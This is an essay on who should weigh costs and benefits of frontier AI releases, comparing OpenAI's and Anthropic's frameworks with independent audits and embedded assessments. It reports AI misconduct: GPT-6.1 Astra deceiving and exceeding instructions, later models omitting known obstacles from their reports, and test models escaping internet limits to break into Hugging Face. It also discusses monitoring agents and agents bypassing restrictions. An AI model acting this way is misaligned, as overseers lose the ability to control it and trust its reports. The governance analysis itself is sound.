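# Who should do the cost-benefit accounting for frontier AI deployment decisions

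## What a deployment decision weighs and who weighs it now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A deployment decision is the choice to release such a model to the public, restrict it, delay it, or use it only inside the company that built it. Each option benefits some people and harms, or may harm, others. Cost-benefit accounting means estimating those benefits and harms and weighing them against each other. The company that built the model currently does most of this accounting, and people disagree about whether it should.

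OpenAI made such a decision on 28 September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in the company's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Jain also said that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its original instructions without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

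Waiting risked forgoing the model's expected benefits. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the main hope for the model was that it would handle tasks without human help. The expected benefit and the feared harm came from nearly the same trait, since a model that works alone saves its user time but may also do things the user never authorised.

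Outside scientists mostly approved of OpenAI's choice but objected to how the company had reached it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the halt great news but said that "such choices should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process" and asked for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted regulation "led by governments and not by AI companies". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but said the information released so far did not show how likely it was to cause harm. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) also gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that no private company should have the responsibility of making it.

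Their complaint is easier to understand alongside the decisions before and after this one. On 3 September OpenAI had released the earlier GPT-6 Astra, after strengthening its protections, even though it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then refused to release GPT-6.1, which deceived and overreached. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller sibling, Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the safety document for that release, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. All three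 choices may have been right, but a reader cannot work out from the public statements how much deception OpenAI would tolerate, or in exchange for what.

### Adding up gains and losses

Cost-benefit analysis puts the gains and losses from a decision in one unit, usually money, and compares the totals. It counts an uncertain loss at its expected value, its size multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a developer could release a model now or repair it first. If it released the model now, then over the next year users and the developer would together gain $500 million, and criminals would use the model for frauds that cost victims $50 million. There would also be a 1% chance of a cyber incident costing $20 billion, an expected loss of $200 million. Repairing the model first would shorten the period of use, reducing both the gains and the fraud losses by a fifth, and would halve the chance of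 the incident.

| Millions of dollars | Release now | Repair first |
|---|---|---|
| Gains to users and developer | 500 | 400 |
| Fraud losses | −50 | −40 |
| Expected loss from a major incident | −200 | −100 |
| Net gain | 250 | 260 |

Both options have a positive net benefit, and repair's is slightly larger. A developer that checked only whether benefits exceed costs would have stopped at the first column, which is why analysts compare an option with its alternatives as well as with doing nothing. The result also depends on the assumed 1% chance. If the true chance is 2.25%, the net gain from releasing now is zero; at 3%, the release loses $150 million. Nobody can observe a rare event often enough to settle such a number, so two honest analysts might estimate 1% and 3% and disagree on whether releasing now brings a net gain.

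The total doesn't show who gains and who loses. Economists usually defend this with the Kaldor-Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in different versions in 1939. A decision passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. (The stricter Pareto standard admits only changes that leave nobody worse off, and very few public decisions would meet it.) In the example, releasing now passes because the winners gain $500 million and the losers expect to lose $250 million, so full compensation would leave the winners with $250 million. But no one has to pay. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraud that the model made easier gets nothing, even though the winners' gains offset her loss in the total. When the harm is a rare disaster, the winners can also afford compensation only on average. If the incident does happen, the losses are $20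 billion, and the winners' entire gain would cover a fortieth of them. One response is to actually compensate the losers, through liability or insurance. Another is to change the sum, for instance with distributional weights, which make a dollar count for more when the person who gains or loses it is poorer.

Governments routinely weigh costs and benefits when they make rules. A regulatory impact analysis is a government's written estimate of what a proposed rule will cost and achieve. The agency proposing the rule describes the problem, then estimates the costs and benefits of the rule and its main alternatives against a baseline, meaning what would happen without the rule. It reports effects that are hard to price as quantities or describes them in words. Since 1981, US presidents have required executive agencies to prepare these analyses for their own major rules, and a separate office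 within the White House budget office reviews them before the rules take effect. No official has to write such an analysis when a company releases a model, because the release is not a government rule. Even if a government began to license frontier models, the analysis would ordinarily cover the licensing rule as a whole, not each model considered for a licence.

### Tolerable harm and net gain

A risk assessment has a narrower purpose than a cost-benefit account. It is meant to determine whether the harm is tolerable, and it can do so without counting any benefits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual stages. An organisation first sets the scope and its criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how severe each harm would be, compares the results with the criteria, and reduces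 the risk until it meets them.

International standards differ on whether benefits belong in this process. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety, defines risk as only the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues give the safety guide priority for frontier AI because they consider protecting life and physical integrity the main objective there.

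The two methods can lead to different decisions about the same model. If a regulator in the example above will tolerate at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major incident, both options fail the risk assessment, even though both show a net gain. Conversely, a harmless chatbot that nobody wants to use would pass any risk assessment but fail a cost-benefit analysis, because its electricity would cost more than its benefits were worth.

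OpenAI's written policy takes the tolerance approach. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and how it responds to them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. On the same day that it held back GPT-6.1, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about risk, as used in other safety-critical industries.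 A safety case, too, covers risks but not benefits. OpenAI described this as an aspiration and conceded that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Jain's explanation of the September decision combined a limit on tolerable harm, the "bar", with a trade-off between persistence and unauthorised behaviour. Baronchelli rejected the trade-off. He told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a vehicle knowing that its brakes sometimes fail. The comparison suits a plain defect, which GPT-6.1's deception arguably was. It suits hacking ability less well, because the same ability has lawful uses. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI can help defenders find and repair security flaws at a scale that was previously impossible, and grants that attackers can exploit the same capabilities.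 A limit on harm alone would leave the benefit to defenders out of the decision. Among developers, Anthropic at least publicly addresses whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, in a "risk-benefit determination".

### Four tasks

"Doing the accounting" covers four tasks, and different bodies can do them. Somebody has to estimate the effects of a release, such as the hours of work it will save and the break-ins it will make possible. Somebody has to value those effects by deciding how many saved hours would make up for a break-in. Somebody should check the estimates, and somebody has to decide whether to go ahead with the release.

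Developers currently estimate the gains and harms of deploying their own models. OpenAI publishes a system card with each new model, which consists largely of the company's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers resistance to misuse, deception of users and obedience to restrictions, and includes a forecast of misbehaviour that OpenAI made by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, its coding tool. The gains are described in the company's advertising. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, the small units of text that a model produces. The system card for those models, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is a separate publication, so anyone who wanted a single account of gains and harms would have to combine its test scores with the advertised productivity claims.

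Valuing is the hardest of the four to see because it happens when a company writes its thresholds, well before any particular model is ready. Ziosi and colleagues observe that this early stage determines which impacts the organisation emphasises, which stakeholders it engages and how much risk it will accept. Law has begun to affect the process in limited ways. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In announcing it, however, OpenAI described its own Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, and the company itself decides when risks count as sufficiently minimised.

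Outside organisations do some of the checking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, both evaluated the alignment of GPT-6 Astra. The institute also examined its monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect misconduct. Their work appears as sections in OpenAI's own system card. Alignment and monitorability both bear on harm, but evaluating them doesn't check whether a model will bring the benefits its maker expects or whether the maker gives those benefits the right weight.

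The decision stays within the company. Under the OpenAI framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from several departments recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result.

The critics in September were asking for different things. Barez wanted outsiders to be able to check how OpenAI had reached its decision. Jackson wanted to take the decision away from the company. Newman-Griffis wanted governments to draw enforceable boundaries, which would also shift some of the valuing to them. OpenAI's own policy proposals ask governments to strengthen public institutions "to conduct pre-deployment evaluations and support independent assessments." That would share the estimating and checking with others, but it would not by itself give anyone outside the company the power to refuse a release.

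### Four answers

Under the first answer, developers would keep all four tasks, because they know their models best, and would be asked to publish their reasoning. Under the second, independent assessors, who test a model or review the developer's claims about it, would do the checking and perhaps some of the estimating. Under the third, a public authority with the power to stop a release would make the decision. Under the fourth, courts and insurers would put a price on harm through damages and premiums, so that developers have to consider that cost when they decide.

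Supporters of these answers disagree partly about facts, including whether anybody can do the calculation. If the chance of a disaster is uncertain by a factor of three, as in the example, moving the calculation to a public office does not make it more exact, and an insurer will struggle to set a premium. Another obstacle, which Barez raised in remarks to the Science Media Centre, is that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation, and training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying fault in place.

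Another dispute is whether to trust estimates from those who profit from a favourable result. The decision not to release GPT-6.1, made when its launch was planned for the following month, is evidence that a developer can rule against its own product. But it is only one case, and it is weak evidence about the releases that went ahead, where outsiders would have found a generous estimate much harder to notice.

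Harm is also unevenly distributed. A release may bring small gains to millions of users and ruin a few thousand people who never used the model, and a favourable total can hide those losses. Courts hear from such people one at a time, after the event. A regulator could protect them in advance if its method of counting revealed their losses.

The last dispute is about the reviewers. Barez, who wants third-party evaluators, also worries that companies will capture regulation for their own benefit. Auditing, medicine and public works have used outside reviewers for decades, including some whose independence failed. That experience bears on how an AI assessor should be paid, what it should be allowed to see and whether it can publish a finding the developer dislikes.

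## The case for leaving the accounting to developers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has set out the fullest version of this case. One stated purpose of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework for catastrophic risks, is to ensure that the benefits of the company's models exceed their costs for the world at large. Anthropic does this weighing itself. The argument for letting a developer do so is that it knows its models, can act quickly, has access to secret evidence and is responsible for the outcome, and that few others are available to do the work.

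The best of these arguments is that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. A developer has trained the model and has usually put it to work before any outsider sees it. When Anthropic wrote the first of its periodic reports on catastrophic risk, the February *Risk Report* (2026), it could draw on its own heavy use of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Employees routinely reported surprising behaviour, and automated monitoring covered most internal use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic also knew how it had trained the previous model, Opus 4.5, and judged the two similar enough for experience with one to be some guide to the other. Someone testing only the finished model would have had none of this information. But a developer with this access can still be inattentive. Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off contractors' conversations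 for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Speed matters because tests go out of date. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for its own board to approve them beforehand. A public agency would presumably be slower than the board. A developer can also halt releases quickly. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It could do this without first proving to anyone that the pause was necessary, though the same freedom also lets a company release a model quickly.

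Some of the evidence is secret for good reason. A convincing public account of how well a model's bioweapon safeguards work might show an attacker how to bypass them, and Anthropic also withholds trade secrets and legally protected information. Whoever weighs the evidence has to be able to see it, but that need not be only the developer. Anthropic's own policy provides for outside reviewers who read an almost complete report under a duty of confidentiality, so secrecy is a reason to choose reviewers carefully rather than to exclude them.

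Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, make the final decision. Neither could later shift responsibility by saying that an assessor or an agency had cleared the model. This accountability is only as good as the published record of what they knew when they decided.

Anthropic also has a practical argument. It wants outside judgements of its reports to carry weight with the public, but finds "no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice" and is treating external review as an experiment. This is true, but it is the argument most likely to weaken with time, since reviewers gain experience by reviewing. Anthropic defends doing its own accounting for now, not permanently. It expects that the best way to make the whole industry safe is for third parties to decide which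 developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require developers to test their most capable models, engage external evaluators and answer to the government.

### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic last updated the policy's web page on 2 December.

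The policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. Each report covers every model Anthropic has released, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than those covered in earlier reports. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't require a new judgement of the benefits. A model could therefore be in public use for months before Anthropic explained whether its benefits justified its risks.

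Staff experts draft the report, beginning with each threat separately. The policy names four:

- chemical or biological weapons of known kinds
- novel weapons of the same sort
- misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them
- automated research that moves fast enough to threaten international security

For each threat, the experts assess the absolute risk, which is all the risk that remains after safeguards, regardless of what other developers do. An overall risk assessment follows, and then the risk-benefit determination. The policy covers that last step in one sentence, which commits Anthropic to explaining whether, and if so why, it believes the benefits justify the risks. It doesn't specify a method or unit for comparing them.

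Colleagues then look for gaps in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and this feedback, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission.

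Anthropic's policy requires a closer look at benefits only when the risks are serious and the company still wants to proceed. Ordinarily, Anthropic only informs the board and the Trust of its decision. Both must explicitly approve the decision to go ahead when marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that from other available models, plays a major role in it. If Anthropic also believes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, it must publish a fuller analysis, including the benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier.

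Outside review is compulsory if the Trust requests it, a power it gained in April, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't tell whether to agree with it. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research. Doubling is a demanding standard because progress compounds. If a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind AI by nine, a year at the doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

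Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed that line. In August it concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, and that its models remained below the threshold. It was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements (Benzinga, 2026, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*). The duty to bring in outsiders thus depends on a measurement that the company finds increasingly hard to make. The Trust could have asked for a review of the August report anyway, but Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*) noted that it had not and thought it should at least do so next time.

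For a compulsory review, the reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, should not depend entirely on AI companies for its income, and needs the Trust's approval. It sees everything Anthropic can legally show it, and Anthropic asks it to publish its comments within 30 days. But it receives the report at about the same time as the board, normally after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, but even then a negative review would not block a release.

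### The February determination

In section 6.2 of the February report, Anthropic described what the world gains from having it among the leading developers. The company can put extra effort into especially useful applications in fields such as life sciences, education and healthcare. It can find ways to make safety practices cheap enough for a competitive business, so that rivals copy them and lawmakers see them as practical. It can also tell governments and the public what its systems can do. Its examples included discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, published methods for testing and aligning models, and its support for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

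Anthropic deliberately counted only benefits that the industry would not provide without it. That is sound economics, since many Claude users would switch to another model if Claude disappeared. But it makes the account about whether Anthropic should remain a frontier company. Nobody could use it to judge whether Opus 4.6 should have been released when it was, a few months later, or with tighter restrictions.

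The determination in section 6.3 takes two sentences and fewer than 70 words, in a report of about a hundred pages. Anthropic first judges the risks to be low for each of its priority threats, with the caveat that its work may be accelerating AI development in ways that are hard to analyse. It then says it believes that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping it in a position to carry out "potentially beneficial activities".

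Anthropic gives no calculation of the costs and benefits. It cites ten thousand scientists as users but doesn't estimate how much time they saved or what they discovered. It doesn't say which groups gain most from its presence or who would bear the losses if its judgement of the risks were wrong. It doesn't compare its release with a slower or more limited one. It also leaves open whether accelerating AI is good or bad overall, and that effect might well outweigh everything else on the list.

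Risk Reports also leave out much of the harm, because they cover only catastrophes. Anthropic has other teams that work on child safety, self-harm, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on jobs, and it argues that the reports are better for concentrating on a few extreme threats. That division makes sense for organising safety research, but it leaves the cost side of a societal cost-benefit test incomplete. In the worked example in the previous section, the $50 million that fraud victims lose every year would not be counted.

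Anthropic has a reasonable defence for keeping its section on benefits short. If the risks are low, even a rough idea of the benefits will settle the matter, and the company said that the section might have to become more important as risks rose. But a low probability can still mean a large expected loss. Suppose a model had a 1-in-10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. Most people would call that chance very low, yet the expected loss is $1 billion, which discounts for charities alone would not offset. Anthropic says that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages when it decides which threats to prioritise, but it did not compare any such estimate with the benefits in the determination.

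### The August determination

By August, Anthropic had raised three of its four risk ratings.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

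In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again found that the societal benefits of current deployment outweighed the identified risks, according to Benzinga, and acknowledged that this could change as its systems grew more capable. It may well have been right both times, since the benefits could have grown along with the risks. But February's determination gave no amounts, so an outsider can't tell how large the margin was then or how much the higher ratings had reduced it.

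Anthropic's list of benefits was longer this time. Mowshowitz summarises it as setting a good example, robust safeguards, openness about risks, support for modest regulation and work on the character and welfare of its models, which together are supposed to make up for pushing AI capabilities forward. Some of these need adjusting before they are counted as benefits. The risk ratings already reflect Anthropic's safeguards, so listing the safeguards as a benefit counts them twice, except to the extent that other companies copy them.

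The treatment of jobs was similarly one-sided, since Anthropic's research on job losses counted in its favour but the losses themselves didn't count against it. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) points out that mass displacement of workers is not among the threats the August report assesses. A reader's comment below the post quotes Anthropic's description of its research on labour market disruption, and Mowshowitz includes that research among the claimed benefits.

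Anthropic put rough numbers on one of the harms. For novel weapons, it estimated that each potential attacker had a 1–10% chance of making a well-resourced attempt, and that each attempt had a 1–10% chance of producing something much worse than Covid. Mowshowitz thought several of the figures were too low, and he could say so because the company had published them. His account of the benefits includes no comparable estimates. He wrote of the verdict, "They would think that," and added that the company obviously could not be objective about it. He still saw merit in both sides of the argument and praised the report for disclosing so many embarrassing failures.

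Anthropic does have more concrete evidence of its benefits. Its annual *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude to cut the time needed to write a report on an Ebola outbreak from as much as a day to under an hour. Cyber defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. Somebody could estimate the harm this prevented from how many of those flaws attackers would have found, how many the defenders repaired, and what the resulting break-ins would have cost. Anthropic would then have at least one quantity to compare with its risks.

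### Limits at other developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a limit on tolerable harm but has no step for weighing benefits. In mid-August, for example, OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Neither defenders nor attackers could use the model until its release in September. The framework required OpenAI to satisfy itself about the safeguards, but not to estimate how the delay affected either group.

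The limit is not completely fixed. In the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This provision makes competition a factor in the decision, but the framework still does not weigh benefits.

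Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also begins with harm. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without additional protection, and a model that reaches one needs a satisfactory safety case before general release. When Google DeepMind introduced the framework in May 2024, it warned that heavy security measures could slow innovation and reduce access to AI, and it wanted to balance those drawbacks against the reduction in risk. This gives benefits some influence over how strict the protections are, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate a particular model's benefits.

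Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, which preceded its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, came closer to Anthropic's position. It said Meta would consider both benefits and risks in deciding how to develop and deploy advanced AI, but would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. Benefits could affect decisions below that limit, but were not supposed to justify an exception to it.

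*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), recounts that in the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February rewrite replaced that general commitment with narrower ones. Anthropic explained that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise it relies largely on its own judgement, including about benefits.

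This makes the quality of the benefit estimate more important than it would be at OpenAI. When benefits can justify a risk, overestimating them can allow the deployment of a model that a firm limit would have stopped.

### Grading its own work

GovAI objects that Anthropic grades its own work, which is almost literally true. Anthropic's plans for improving its protections are, in its words, "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", not hard commitments. The company also chooses the threats, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results trigger an outside review. Each of those choices may be defensible, but together they allow an honest mistake or a hopeful assumption to last from the first draft to the final decision without being checked by anyone who has both the information and a reason to challenge it.

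Anthropic's nearest thing to such a person is an employee. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer have a route to the board. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are useful, and employees understand the evidence better than most outsiders would. But they depend on the company for their living, and they can complain about a decision but can't change it. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

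Anthropic has also obtained outside reviews that its policy did not require. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that one section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It later reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that second review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). If the policy had required the review, METR would have been free to publish anything that wasn't confidential, but Anthropic could set its own terms for a voluntary one. METR expects different terms in future.

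## The case for independent assessors

METR reviews parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports by invitation and largely on Anthropic's terms. Supporters of independent assessment want outside checks to become routine and the company under review to have less control over them.

Developers do not foresee all the harm they may do to others. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test got around the limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers also have a motive to think their precautions are sufficient, because they pay for every extra safeguard and every week of delay, while outsiders suffer much of the harm from having too few safeguards. Even an honest company may therefore stop looking for problems too early.

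*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information would not solve this, because much of the evidence is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret. Public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether the result would hold elsewhere, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. Investors have the same difficulty with a company's accounts, so they rely on an auditor who has seen the books.

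Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that evaluates AI models. All three organizations would probably get more work under the proposal. This is a reason for some caution about the paper's preference for private auditors over sole reliance on governments, but the point about confidential evidence holds regardless of the authors' interests.

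### What an audit would cover

Under the proposal, auditors would have deep, secure access to a company's unpublished information. They would check whether its safety and security claims are true. They would also compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice, because a company's claims can be true even when its precautions are weak.

The audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. This list is broader than the one in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which deal only with catastrophes. The auditors would also examine the whole company, because tests of a single model can mislead. A model might refuse every dangerous request in a test while the company's own engineers use a version with fewer safeguards.

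The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice and is the recommended baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more confidential information and less trust in the company's statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now a company determined to mislead its auditors might succeed.

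Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state its assumptions and expire when they no longer hold, because a company may change a model or the software around it within days. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A separate body, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

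### Working inside the company

Outside assessors have mostly tested models without seeing how companies use them. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had worked on testing with the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It had given assessors early and near-final versions of its o3 model and reported their findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant".

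An embedded assessment goes further by giving outside assessors employee-like access inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by GovAI, describes two early attempts. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave substantial analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

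Charnock and colleagues want assessors to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. A company that refused a request for more information would have to give the assessor a specific reason. The assessments would cover at least three subjects, all concerning AI that the company uses internally:

- whether its monitors detect harmful behaviour by AI agents, and whether staff follow up the alerts
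- whether agents can bypass the restrictions on them
- whether models remain aligned from training through to use

The assessor would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company would see each report first and could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unwelcome. The assessor would tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions.

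A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and the company would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. Assessors would not gain the power to stop a release, but they would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body. As the practice matured, they would also take these concerns to a government body if the company's own procedures had failed.

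### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

The chief executives of both companies promised employee-like access in September. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

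A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. The table compares three of the arrangements. The OpenAI terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

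| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
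| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |
| Use of findings | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff say | Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

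The limit on Transluce matters most for deployment decisions. A model awaiting release is still internal, so the public could not read Transluce's results on it until OpenAI had decided. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI set out its principles in September, it wanted developers to have time to fix problems before findings were published. A delay is sensible when a finding would show attackers how to defeat a safeguard, but if it lasts beyond the release, the finding is useless for deciding whether to release.

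OpenAI has kept more control over scope than its chief executive's promise suggested. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce may request further access, but OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will publish what it requested and what it got. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects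 to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

METR and Transluce can both displease a developer without losing a fee. Donations provide most of METR's funding, and it accepts neither funding from AI companies nor donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. Transluce is accepting no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI is covering the cost of computing. It is less clear that donors could support such work at every frontier developer indefinitely.

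Both companies have rules on conflicts of interest. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, and OpenAI also vets the staff whom Transluce sends. Goodfire's independence is less clear because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire, but a similar offer to an auditor of company accounts would raise questions about the auditor's independence.

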